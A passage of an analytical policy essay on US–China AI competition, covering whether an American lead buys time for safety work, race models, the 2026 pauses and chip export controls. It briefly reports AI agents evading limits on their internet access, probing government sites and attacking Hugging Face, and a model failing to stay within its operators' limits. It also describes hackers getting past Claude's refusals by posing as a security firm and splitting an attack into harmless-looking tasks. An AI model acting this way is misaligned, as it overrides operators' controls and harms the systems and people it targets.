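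Jensen and Atalan would put the National Security Council and the National Economic Council jointly in charge. The State Department would choose priority countries, and the Commerce Department would assemble groups of companies and handle licences. The US International Development Finance Corporation would finance power stations, cable connections and data centres in poorer countries, while the Export-Import Bank would offer loans and guarantees to American firms building there. They suggest one regional cluster in the Caucasus, using Azerbaijani energy and Turkish construction companies, and another in Southeast Asia with Japan. The Treasury would help track the money behind China's AI industry and the smuggling of chips.

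This is a specific and mostly sensible plan for competing with Huawei, but its historical argument is less convincing. Jensen and Atalan recall that Britain opposed the Suez Canal, then bought Egypt's 44% shareholding in 1875, once the canal had become essential to British trade. This supports their claim that infrastructure brings power, but not the idea that whoever builds first will keep that power. Britain gained great influence despite arriving late, and Egypt nationalised the canal in 1956.

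The essay does not mention loss of control, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or catastrophic risk. When Jensen and Atalan discuss security, they mean keeping chips from smugglers and protecting networks and infrastructure. They ask Congress to cut duplicate regulation while preserving protections for competition, privacy and cybersecurity. The omission matters because they present tokenpolitik as a grand strategy for the coming decades, not only as a proposal for export finance. A government could carry out every recommendation without learning whether the models in its new data centres would follow their operators' instructions. A simple addition would be for the lenders to require borrowers to report serious AI incidents.

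### Spending on safety research

Disputes over AI regulation often obscure the separate question of how much to spend on safety research. Safety rules impose requirements that may delay companies, but a government can fund safety research without slowing anyone down. Someone who agrees with everything Sacks says about state laws could still want to spend ten times as much on learning how to control AI systems. Safety research does, however, compete with model development for chips and researchers' time.

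There is no reliable total for global spending on safety research. The leading American laboratories do not publish accounts that separate it from their other research, and federal money passes through several agencies. Training a model to follow instructions also makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reasonably count the cost as either safety research or product development.

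The available figures for spending on safety research are small. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government bodies in the field, says it receives £66 million a year, or roughly $90 million. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million international fund for alignment research. METR and Apollo together spend about $20 million a year, if Alexander's guesses are right. Google would spend the British institute's annual budget in a little over four hours at its planned rate of capital spending for 2026.

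That comparison exaggerates the imbalance. Google's money buys buildings and machines that earn revenue for years, and its own safety researchers use some of those machines. A better measure would be the share of a laboratory's compute that goes to safety research. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence, over four years. It dissolved the team responsible in 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount. The share at the leading laboratories in 2026 is unknown. Safety research could receive many times more than the public budgets suggest and still receive a small fraction of what the laboratories spend on making models more capable.

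### National power and catastrophic risk

The premises about wide use, early adoption and the burden of rules mainly concern national power, and some good evidence supports them. A country that uses AI widely, supplies it to others and avoids pointless paperwork will probably be richer and better armed than one that doesn't. Many people would support the Action Plan for that reason alone.

To show that scale makes a catastrophe less likely, an advocate first has to explain how more data centres or exports would reduce risk. Suppose a company in Jakarta rents an American model instead of downloading a Chinese one. If an employee tries to use it to design a weapon, the American developer might notice and cut off access. Someone can check whether this explanation holds, whereas "leadership" and "dominance" only name a hoped-for result.

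The advocate then needs evidence that the path works in practice. It would help to know how often developers detect such attempts, and whether the people they cut off download an open-weight model the same day. An increase in American sales would not be evidence on either point.

Finally, for the case to hold, scale has to do more good than the same effort spent directly on safety. An extra billion dollars would raise Google's planned capital spending for 2026 by about half a percent, or fund Britain's AI Security Institute for 11 years. It may be hard to spend that much on safety research quickly, because few people have the skills to do it, and some kinds of industrial spending could reduce risk more cheaply. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to build data centres and sell AI abroad. Public money spent on projects that would have gone ahead anyway adds no safety, even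 if scale does reduce risk.

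## Whether a lead over China buys time for safety work

In the most developed account of how an American lead could prevent a catastrophe, the lead gives developers time for safety work. A developer many months ahead of its closest rival, unlike one only a few days ahead, can stop at a dangerous point, find out whether its system is safe, and still finish first. On this view, chips, power stations and export controls all contribute to safety because they let American companies pause for longer without being overtaken.

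A lead over China makes time for safety work only if the lead lasts longer than the work takes and somebody chooses to use it for that work.

### The case made by Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a large enough lead over China would give the United States time for safety work. He expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months. Developers would then have to control systems smarter than themselves with untested methods. They might need to pause for six months in the middle of the explosion, or move a large share of their compute from capabilities to safety. He thought the United States could use part of a two-year lead this way, but would almost certainly race ahead for fear of China if its lead were only two months.

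Aschenbrenner considered a treaty between equals fanciful. If a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up, each side would gain so much by cheating that neither could trust the other. He expected a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. Washington would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

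Amodei was slower to favour delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run training and deployment more carefully, improve alignment and interpretability, and test models for longer.

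He calls this policy pacing, and says it does not mean halting training. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that this would require an antitrust exemption. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with China, ranging from a narrow ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

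Amodei writes, in a passage quoted by Qian, that if the democracies slow down by themselves and lose more time than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies carry on as before. After 16 months, the American companies will have made eight months' progress and the Chinese companies 16, so the eight-month delay will have used up the lead.

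That is less than the year or two Amodei wants. He hopes to make up the difference with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. But the danger he considers most urgent could come before much of that extra lead does. He fears that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

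The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if the lead grows because China slows down, which is the purpose of chip controls, but they conflict if it grows because American companies speed up. Qian found that people also hope to widen the gap by pushing American AI forward, including by having AI improve itself. Suppose a building programme lengthens the lead from seven months to ten but brings dangerous systems a year closer. The United States would gain three months it could use for a delay but lose 12 months of preparation time.

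### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to relate a lead to safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

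A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader would like to take full precautions, but every precaution makes it easier for the follower to overtake by taking fewer. To do that, the follower has to set its own safety level below *s* − *D*. It then wins the race and can expect a payoff of just under *s* − *D*. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as

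*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. At that level the follower can expect a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or holds back. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the follower could expect 0.3 from overtaking and only 0.25 from holding back, so it would cut its precautions and win.

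| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

A larger lead makes the leader safer if nothing else changes. But if the policy that raises the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 also raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of disaster stays at 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the policy makes everyone less safe despite the larger lead. Chip controls could plausibly raise both, since they slow Chinese developers and may also convince Beijing that an American victory would be intolerable.

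Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but this calculation uses only the follower's. In the model, then, the Chinese government's fear of an American victory matters more than Americans' fear of a Chinese one.

Risk also depends on the number of teams. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average risk of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. With more teams, the best two are usually closer together. This is a problem for the argument that a lead over China buys time, because the teams at the front of the AI race are all American. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, matched Anthropic's best on Epoch AI's capabilities index and was three points behind on another index. The lead that matters to OpenAI is its lead over Anthropic and Google, which is close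 to zero. Being far ahead of China gives these companies time only if they stop racing one another, which Amodei's second step is meant to achieve.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.5 and the same range of capabilities, two teams both take full precautions if neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If they know all the capabilities, the average risk is 42%, because teams that learn they are close in capability cut their precautions to win. The United States and China can test each other's released models, so neither is likely to stay ignorant.

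The model is too optimistic about leads because it assumes that the leader gains nothing by winning by a wider margin and so uses its entire lead for safety. But a company that releases an AI system three months earlier gains three months of sales, and its managers may also underestimate the risk of disaster. So *D*/*e* is better read as the maximum safety a lead allows than as a forecast of how much developers will choose.

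### Cheaper safety and cheaper computing

The "safety tax" is the performance or speed that a developer gives up to make its system safe. In the model above, if each precaution lowered a team's score by only half as much, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 would support a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, the same improvement as doubling the lead. This fits a general result in Armstrong and colleagues' paper, that risk falls whenever teams gain less by skimping on precautions. Safety research that lowers the safety tax could therefore replace part of a lead, and it gives a rival much less to fear than a bigger data centre does.

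Making computing cheaper has less predictable effects. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Mckay Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. It finds that subsidising a developer often improves safety if that developer is much more careful or productive than its rivals, but can often be harmful if it is only somewhat more so.

A hypothetical example shows how both could be true. Suppose a careful developer would avoid disaster 60% of the time and its rival 50%, and each is equally likely to win. The overall chance of avoiding disaster is 55%. A subsidy raises the careful developer's chance of winning to 70%, but it also intensifies competition, so both developers cut their precautions and each becomes five percentage points less likely to avoid disaster. The overall chance falls to 52%. If the two had started at 90% and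 30%, the same changes would have raised the overall chance from 60% to 67%.

Cheap power and fast permits for American companies are subsidies of this kind. Their effect on risk may therefore depend on whether American developers are much more careful than Chinese ones, and the evidence on that is mixed. American companies often hold their best models back for months, while ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company.

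In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked when a state will deploy a risky technology before it has learned to minimise the dangers. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the technology unless it catches up. In these cases, a lead protects against recklessness on both sides. They do not extend this conclusion to highly adversarial rivals, and many American officials describe the United States and China that way.

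A larger lead does not always make an agreement easier to reach either. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It found that when being ahead is very valuable, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expected China to make a deal once it was certain to lose.

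The New Indian Express applies another model to Amodei's essay. The model comes from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The column argues that Amodei assumes this outcome and tries to prevent it with export controls. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not raise that expectation.

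In Armstrong and colleagues' model, chip controls could still give the leader time for more precautions while the follower kept moving as fast as it could. But nobody has fitted any of these models to the behaviour of actual AI companies, so their numbers are only illustrative.

### How long the American lead is

Analysts usually measure the lead in months by checking when American models first reached the scores of today's best Chinese models. By this method, Epoch AI puts the average gap at about seven months, according to ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months, and Sacks claimed six to nine months in June 2026.

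These comparisons cover only models available to the public or selected customers, and American companies often have better ones that nobody outside has tried. In Noahpinion's example, Anthropic finished training Mythos in January 2026, began using it internally in February, and released a preview in April. In August, China's Zhipu released GLM-5.3 and said it came close to Mythos. That puts Zhipu four months behind if we count from the preview and seven if we count from the end of training. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's figure to account for the delay before release, which makes the lead about nine months.

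The gap also varies by skill. In Zhipu's own results, which nobody had independently verified, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, slightly above the later Mythos 5. But it scored 54.4% on turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 78% for Mythos 5. An official who saw only the first result might think the US lead had disappeared.

The 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best American model 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7% ahead in February 2025. The figures are based on the votes of people who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. These votes may understate the gap, because people asking everyday questions may hardly notice a difference that is obvious in hard programming work. A government also can't work out from a percentage how long it could wait without losing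 the lead.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American laboratories would be about 13 months ahead of the Chinese ones if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American models. According to ChinaTalk, it based this on an estimate that the American laboratories have 16 times as much compute, and on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. The institute estimates that Chinese developers close half of that gap by distilling American models. This second estimate rests partly on DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, and ChinaTalk warns that such evidence is scarce.

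### What slowing down would cost

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to stay out of the wind. They can distill American models, buy training data months later at a fraction of the price, and read about methods American companies have already shown to work. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to follow, so they slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down alone without necessarily losing its lead.

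In the institute's figures, a 13-month lead corresponds to sixteen times as much compute. That is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If that relation holds, American companies that halved the compute they use for frontier development would lose roughly three months of their lead. The whole lead is seven to nine months, so the loss would be large, but most of the lead would remain.

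Delaying the release of finished models would sacrifice less of the American lead. If American companies waited an extra six months before each release, Chinese developers would have roughly six months' less new material to copy, and the gap might hardly change. But ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. A laboratory could spend those six months using its unreleased model to build the next one. Delaying release protects the public from a model that outsiders might misuse, but it does little to delay the development of a system that the company itself cannot control.

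American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. OpenAI says its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Programming is especially hard to protect, because the customer has to see the code and the steps the model takes on the customer's computer. In September 2026 Alibaba was linked to a campaign of 151 million exchanges with American models, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

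If the defences succeed, the lead could grow from seven months towards 13. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would slow China less. Supporters of pacing therefore can't count on the full benefit of both a longer lead and China slowing down when the US does.

### The pauses of 2026

American companies stopped some work for safety reasons in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this part of training, a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training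 environments for several weeks.

In late September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits its operators set in internal tests. By the second half of November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

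These decisions undermine the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, because OpenAI accepted delays while Anthropic and Google were close behind. But most of the pauses followed failures that had already happened, and each company decided for itself when to resume. The two weeks in August were about 7% of a seven-month lead, far less than the six months Aschenbrenner thought might be necessary.

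It is also hard to tell whether the lead over China made any of these pauses possible. OpenAI might have stopped after its agents attacked another company even if Chinese models had been just as good, because continuing risked a second attack. Mythos is a clearer case of a company using a lead, because Anthropic could hold the model back while no competitor offered anything similar, though it was already using the model internally.

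Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires for more capable models. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were not ready, but Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

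This turns the argument from time into company policy. It makes some sense because a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But it leaves the public without protection when the race is closest, which is when both Aschenbrenner and Armstrong et al. expect the danger to be greatest. An American rival can also prevent a pause as easily as a Chinese one.

### Who decides when to slow down

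*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting him set the pace. When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in front can gain from a slower race. That possible gain is a good reason for someone outside the industry to enforce the limits, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong, and slowing down would also cost Anthropic sales.

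Amodei moved in that direction two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also admits a drawback in Anthropic's strategy of setting an example of safe practice for other companies to copy. The example has more influence if Anthropic leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field.

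In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports much of the proposed law and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says. He doubts that the companies' voluntary promises will be enough. He writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access the companies promised, because protecting trade secrets makes such access expensive and inconvenient. Amodei also promises to stop if he ever concludes that AI can't be built safely, and Zvi complains that Amodei does not explain how he would find out.

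Sacks's remark that "every month counts" shows how people can cite the lead as a reason to reject any delay. If the United States cannot give up even one month, its lead provides no time for safety work. An official who wants the country to stay ahead so that it has time to be careful will end up arguing against taking that time, unless the official can say how long a lead would be enough.

### How far ahead is far enough

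Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, although several people told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with pacing. Amodei gives no number either, and writes that the lead should be "as large as possible". Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical, because Americans keep finding other Chinese strengths to worry about, regardless of what tests of the models show. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

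In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that the question is still too imprecise to answer. He asks which capabilities the United States should lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He accepts that the country can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it.

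A government could still provisionally estimate the lead it needs by adding a margin for error to the time that the necessary testing and repairs would take. If the work took six months and officials wanted a three-month margin, they would need a nine-month lead, which ChinaTalk estimates the United States already has. If the work took two years, as Amodei's upper figure suggests, the current lead would be too short by every estimate, and the United States would need China to slow down as well.

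The government would also have to decide in advance when to start using the lead for safety work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress and their colleagues suggest setting thresholds at which automated AI research would be likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads existing AI more quickly. They want to extend the American lead over China to gain more time to manage risks, but they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

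Any such threshold has to be measured, and AI developers don't agree on how. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal. In November 2026, as Zvi reported in *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. Better models have lower scores. OpenAI published how its own scores had improved over time and called on other companies to do the same.

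The measure takes little compute, and its results are hard to dispute if every company uses the same text and adjusts for differences in how models divide it into tokens. But OpenAI proposed it for pretraining, the initial training on ordinary text. In the SemiAnalysis projection that Qian cites, pretraining takes only 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026. A company could stay within a limit on pretraining perplexity and still make its models much better at programming, hacking or AI research in later stages of training.

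## Whether market share gives control over how AI is built and used

American scale might also reduce risk by giving the United States control over how other countries build and use AI. American suppliers can refuse a customer, attach conditions to a sale or cut off a service, and this gives the United States more leverage if most of the world runs on American chips and models than if few foreign customers do.

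The power that comes from market share makes a catastrophe less likely only if the supplier keeps some control over its product after selling it and uses that control for safety. A company that hosts a model keeps much more control than one that sells chips or publishes a model's weights.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

When a company hosts a model on its own machines, customers send requests and get answers but never receive the weights. The company can record the requests and use a second program to check them for misuse. It can also close an account, withdraw the model from everyone at once, or train the model to refuse some requests.

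In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They got round the model's refusals by claiming to work for a security firm and splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Over the next ten days Anthropic closed their accounts and warned victims, but the hackers had already broken into a few of their targets. If they had run an open-weight model on their own servers, its developer could not have seen the attack or stopped it.

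Providers also promise many customers not to look at their data. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some storage and AI services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft acted only because journalists had found out, and it said it had not read the unit's content during its review. The Guardian then reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

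Closing an account works best when the customer has no other suitable model to use. The best open-weight models are roughly half a year behind the American frontier, so refusing to serve a determined user may delay them by about that long. If an open-weight model already has the skill the user wants, the delay is only the time it takes to download it. Developers train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this with further training. Pranav Gade and colleagues did so with a version of Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200.

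The main weakness in the idea that market share controls misuse is that people planning a catastrophe can choose a model outside that share. If American companies hosted 95% of the world's AI use and the other 5% ran on open weights, a terrorist group would use the open weights. A large share does help with people who misuse whatever model their employer provides, but they are less likely to be planning a catastrophe.

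American market share could still matter indirectly, by taking revenue from the Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. But Alibaba can fund its Qwen models from its cloud and shopping businesses. Beijing can affect the supply of open weights more than any American sales campaign could, since Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest model soon after the commerce ministry drafted its export ban.

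American companies publish weights too. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and the AI Action Plan encourages other companies to do the same so that the world builds on American models. Publishing weights is useful because a hospital can keep its patients' records on its own machines and outside researchers can study the model closely. But a country that wins customers this way gives up the ability to monitor them or cut them off.

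### Conditions on chip sales

Customers can't copy a chip the way they can copy a file. Nvidia's best chips are also scarce, so the United States can ask for a lot in return for access to them. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to phase out Chinese hardware around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. Microsoft said the deal came with a binding agreement to develop AI securely and responsibly, backed by assurances to the US and UAE governments.

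In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The public summaries of these terms cover who gets the chips and how the buyers must guard them, but not whether anyone tests the models that customers train on them.

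Sellers could also check where a chip is. A server in Singapore can send a coded message that only that chip can answer, then time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. A round trip to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A busy network can also delay a reply, so a late one justifies an inspection but does not prove that someone has smuggled the chip.

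Conditions on chip sales that give the United States more control can also reduce its market share. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips, and Nvidia has developed an optional version of these checks. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking.

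A Chinese company can also use a chip that stays where the seller sent it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. After the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, The Straits Times reported that a White House official had accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. Beijing disputes the accusation. The rentals increased American technology's share of world compute while giving Chinese developers the computing power that the export controls were meant to deny them.

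The United States tried to close this gap on 19 November 2026. A new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the government presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, so sellers can't avoid the rule by not asking (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

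In 2024, DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 chips similar to the H100. With 750 chips, it would have needed about five months. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model of that size below the limit, though it would struggle to train a 2026 frontier model. The rule counts separate data centres together only if they are linked, so a company might also rent a little computing power in each of several unconnected ones and use it to answer customers' requests.

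The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In its announcement, BIS (2026) noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

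Export controls also depend on the companies that apply them. In November a House committee released licence records showing, in its words, that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for sales to Chinese companies (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). In early December lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. Huang reportedly acknowledged for the first time that some of the company's chips had been smuggled to China (The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s top lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang*). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance (Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026)). Nvidia says it has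 an export compliance team, and it has announced new safeguards.

Even perfect enforcement would leave a gap on safety, because whether a data centre needs a licence depends mainly on its location and where its customers are headquartered. A company in Ohio could train a dangerous model on 100,000 of the same chips, skip all testing, and break none of these conditions. The November rule tightened control over where computing power goes, but it also removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and that never took practical effect. The government could make safety testing a condition of chip licences, but this rule does not.

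### Whether selling chips to China keeps it dependent

David Sacks and Nvidia argue that the United States should keep selling some chips to China as well. Most AI developers write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. If Chinese developers can keep buying Nvidia chips, they have less reason to rewrite those programs for Huawei chips, which leaves Huawei with less money and fewer users to help it improve. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

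In April 2026 Nvidia's Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). By December he was warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Nvidia's supporters also argue that foreign sales pay for research that keeps American companies ahead.

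Zvi Mowshowitz argues that chips matter because of what their owners can do with them. If the United States sells China computing power to stop it from building its own, China gets that power immediately. He also doubts that sales would slow Huawei much, because Chinese demand exceeds supply and Beijing already treats chip production as vital to its security. Dario Amodei objected more bluntly in September 2025, saying that selling these chips was "mortgaging our future as a country" (Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*).

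Zvi also objects that dependence on American chips does not bring dependence on American models. Qwen runs on Nvidia chips, and Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Moving a model to another company's chips means rewriting the programs that do its heaviest calculations and checking that the results still match. That can take engineers months, but a large company can pay for that work. A customer of a hosted model may not notice that the chips have changed, and can often switch to a competitor's model by editing a few lines of code.

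Some evidence supports Nvidia's argument about lock-in. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, ran into repeated failures and returned to Nvidia's for training, while still trying to use Huawei's for inference. Training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without errors, so a less mature chip causes more trouble in training than in inference. But the United States can use this dependence only by threatening to stop sales, and every such threat gives China another reason to stop relying on Nvidia.

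Nvidia's H200 chip was the main test. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications to sell it to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, buyers had to screen their own users, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. The government also collected a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

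By May, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell (PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)). The approvals let Tencent buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon says both companies have ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list, and doubted that anyone had seriously reviewed the security risk (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)).

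Then Beijing kept most of the chips out. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, and that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 chips, so the sales figure and the Hong Kong figure probably count different chips. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China.

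Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen two days later, but American policy did not change. Treasury Secretary Bessent said afterwards that the H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy and that no further restrictions on older chips were needed. He attributed Nvidia's decision to a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies "as they try to build out their own chip stack" (Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*).

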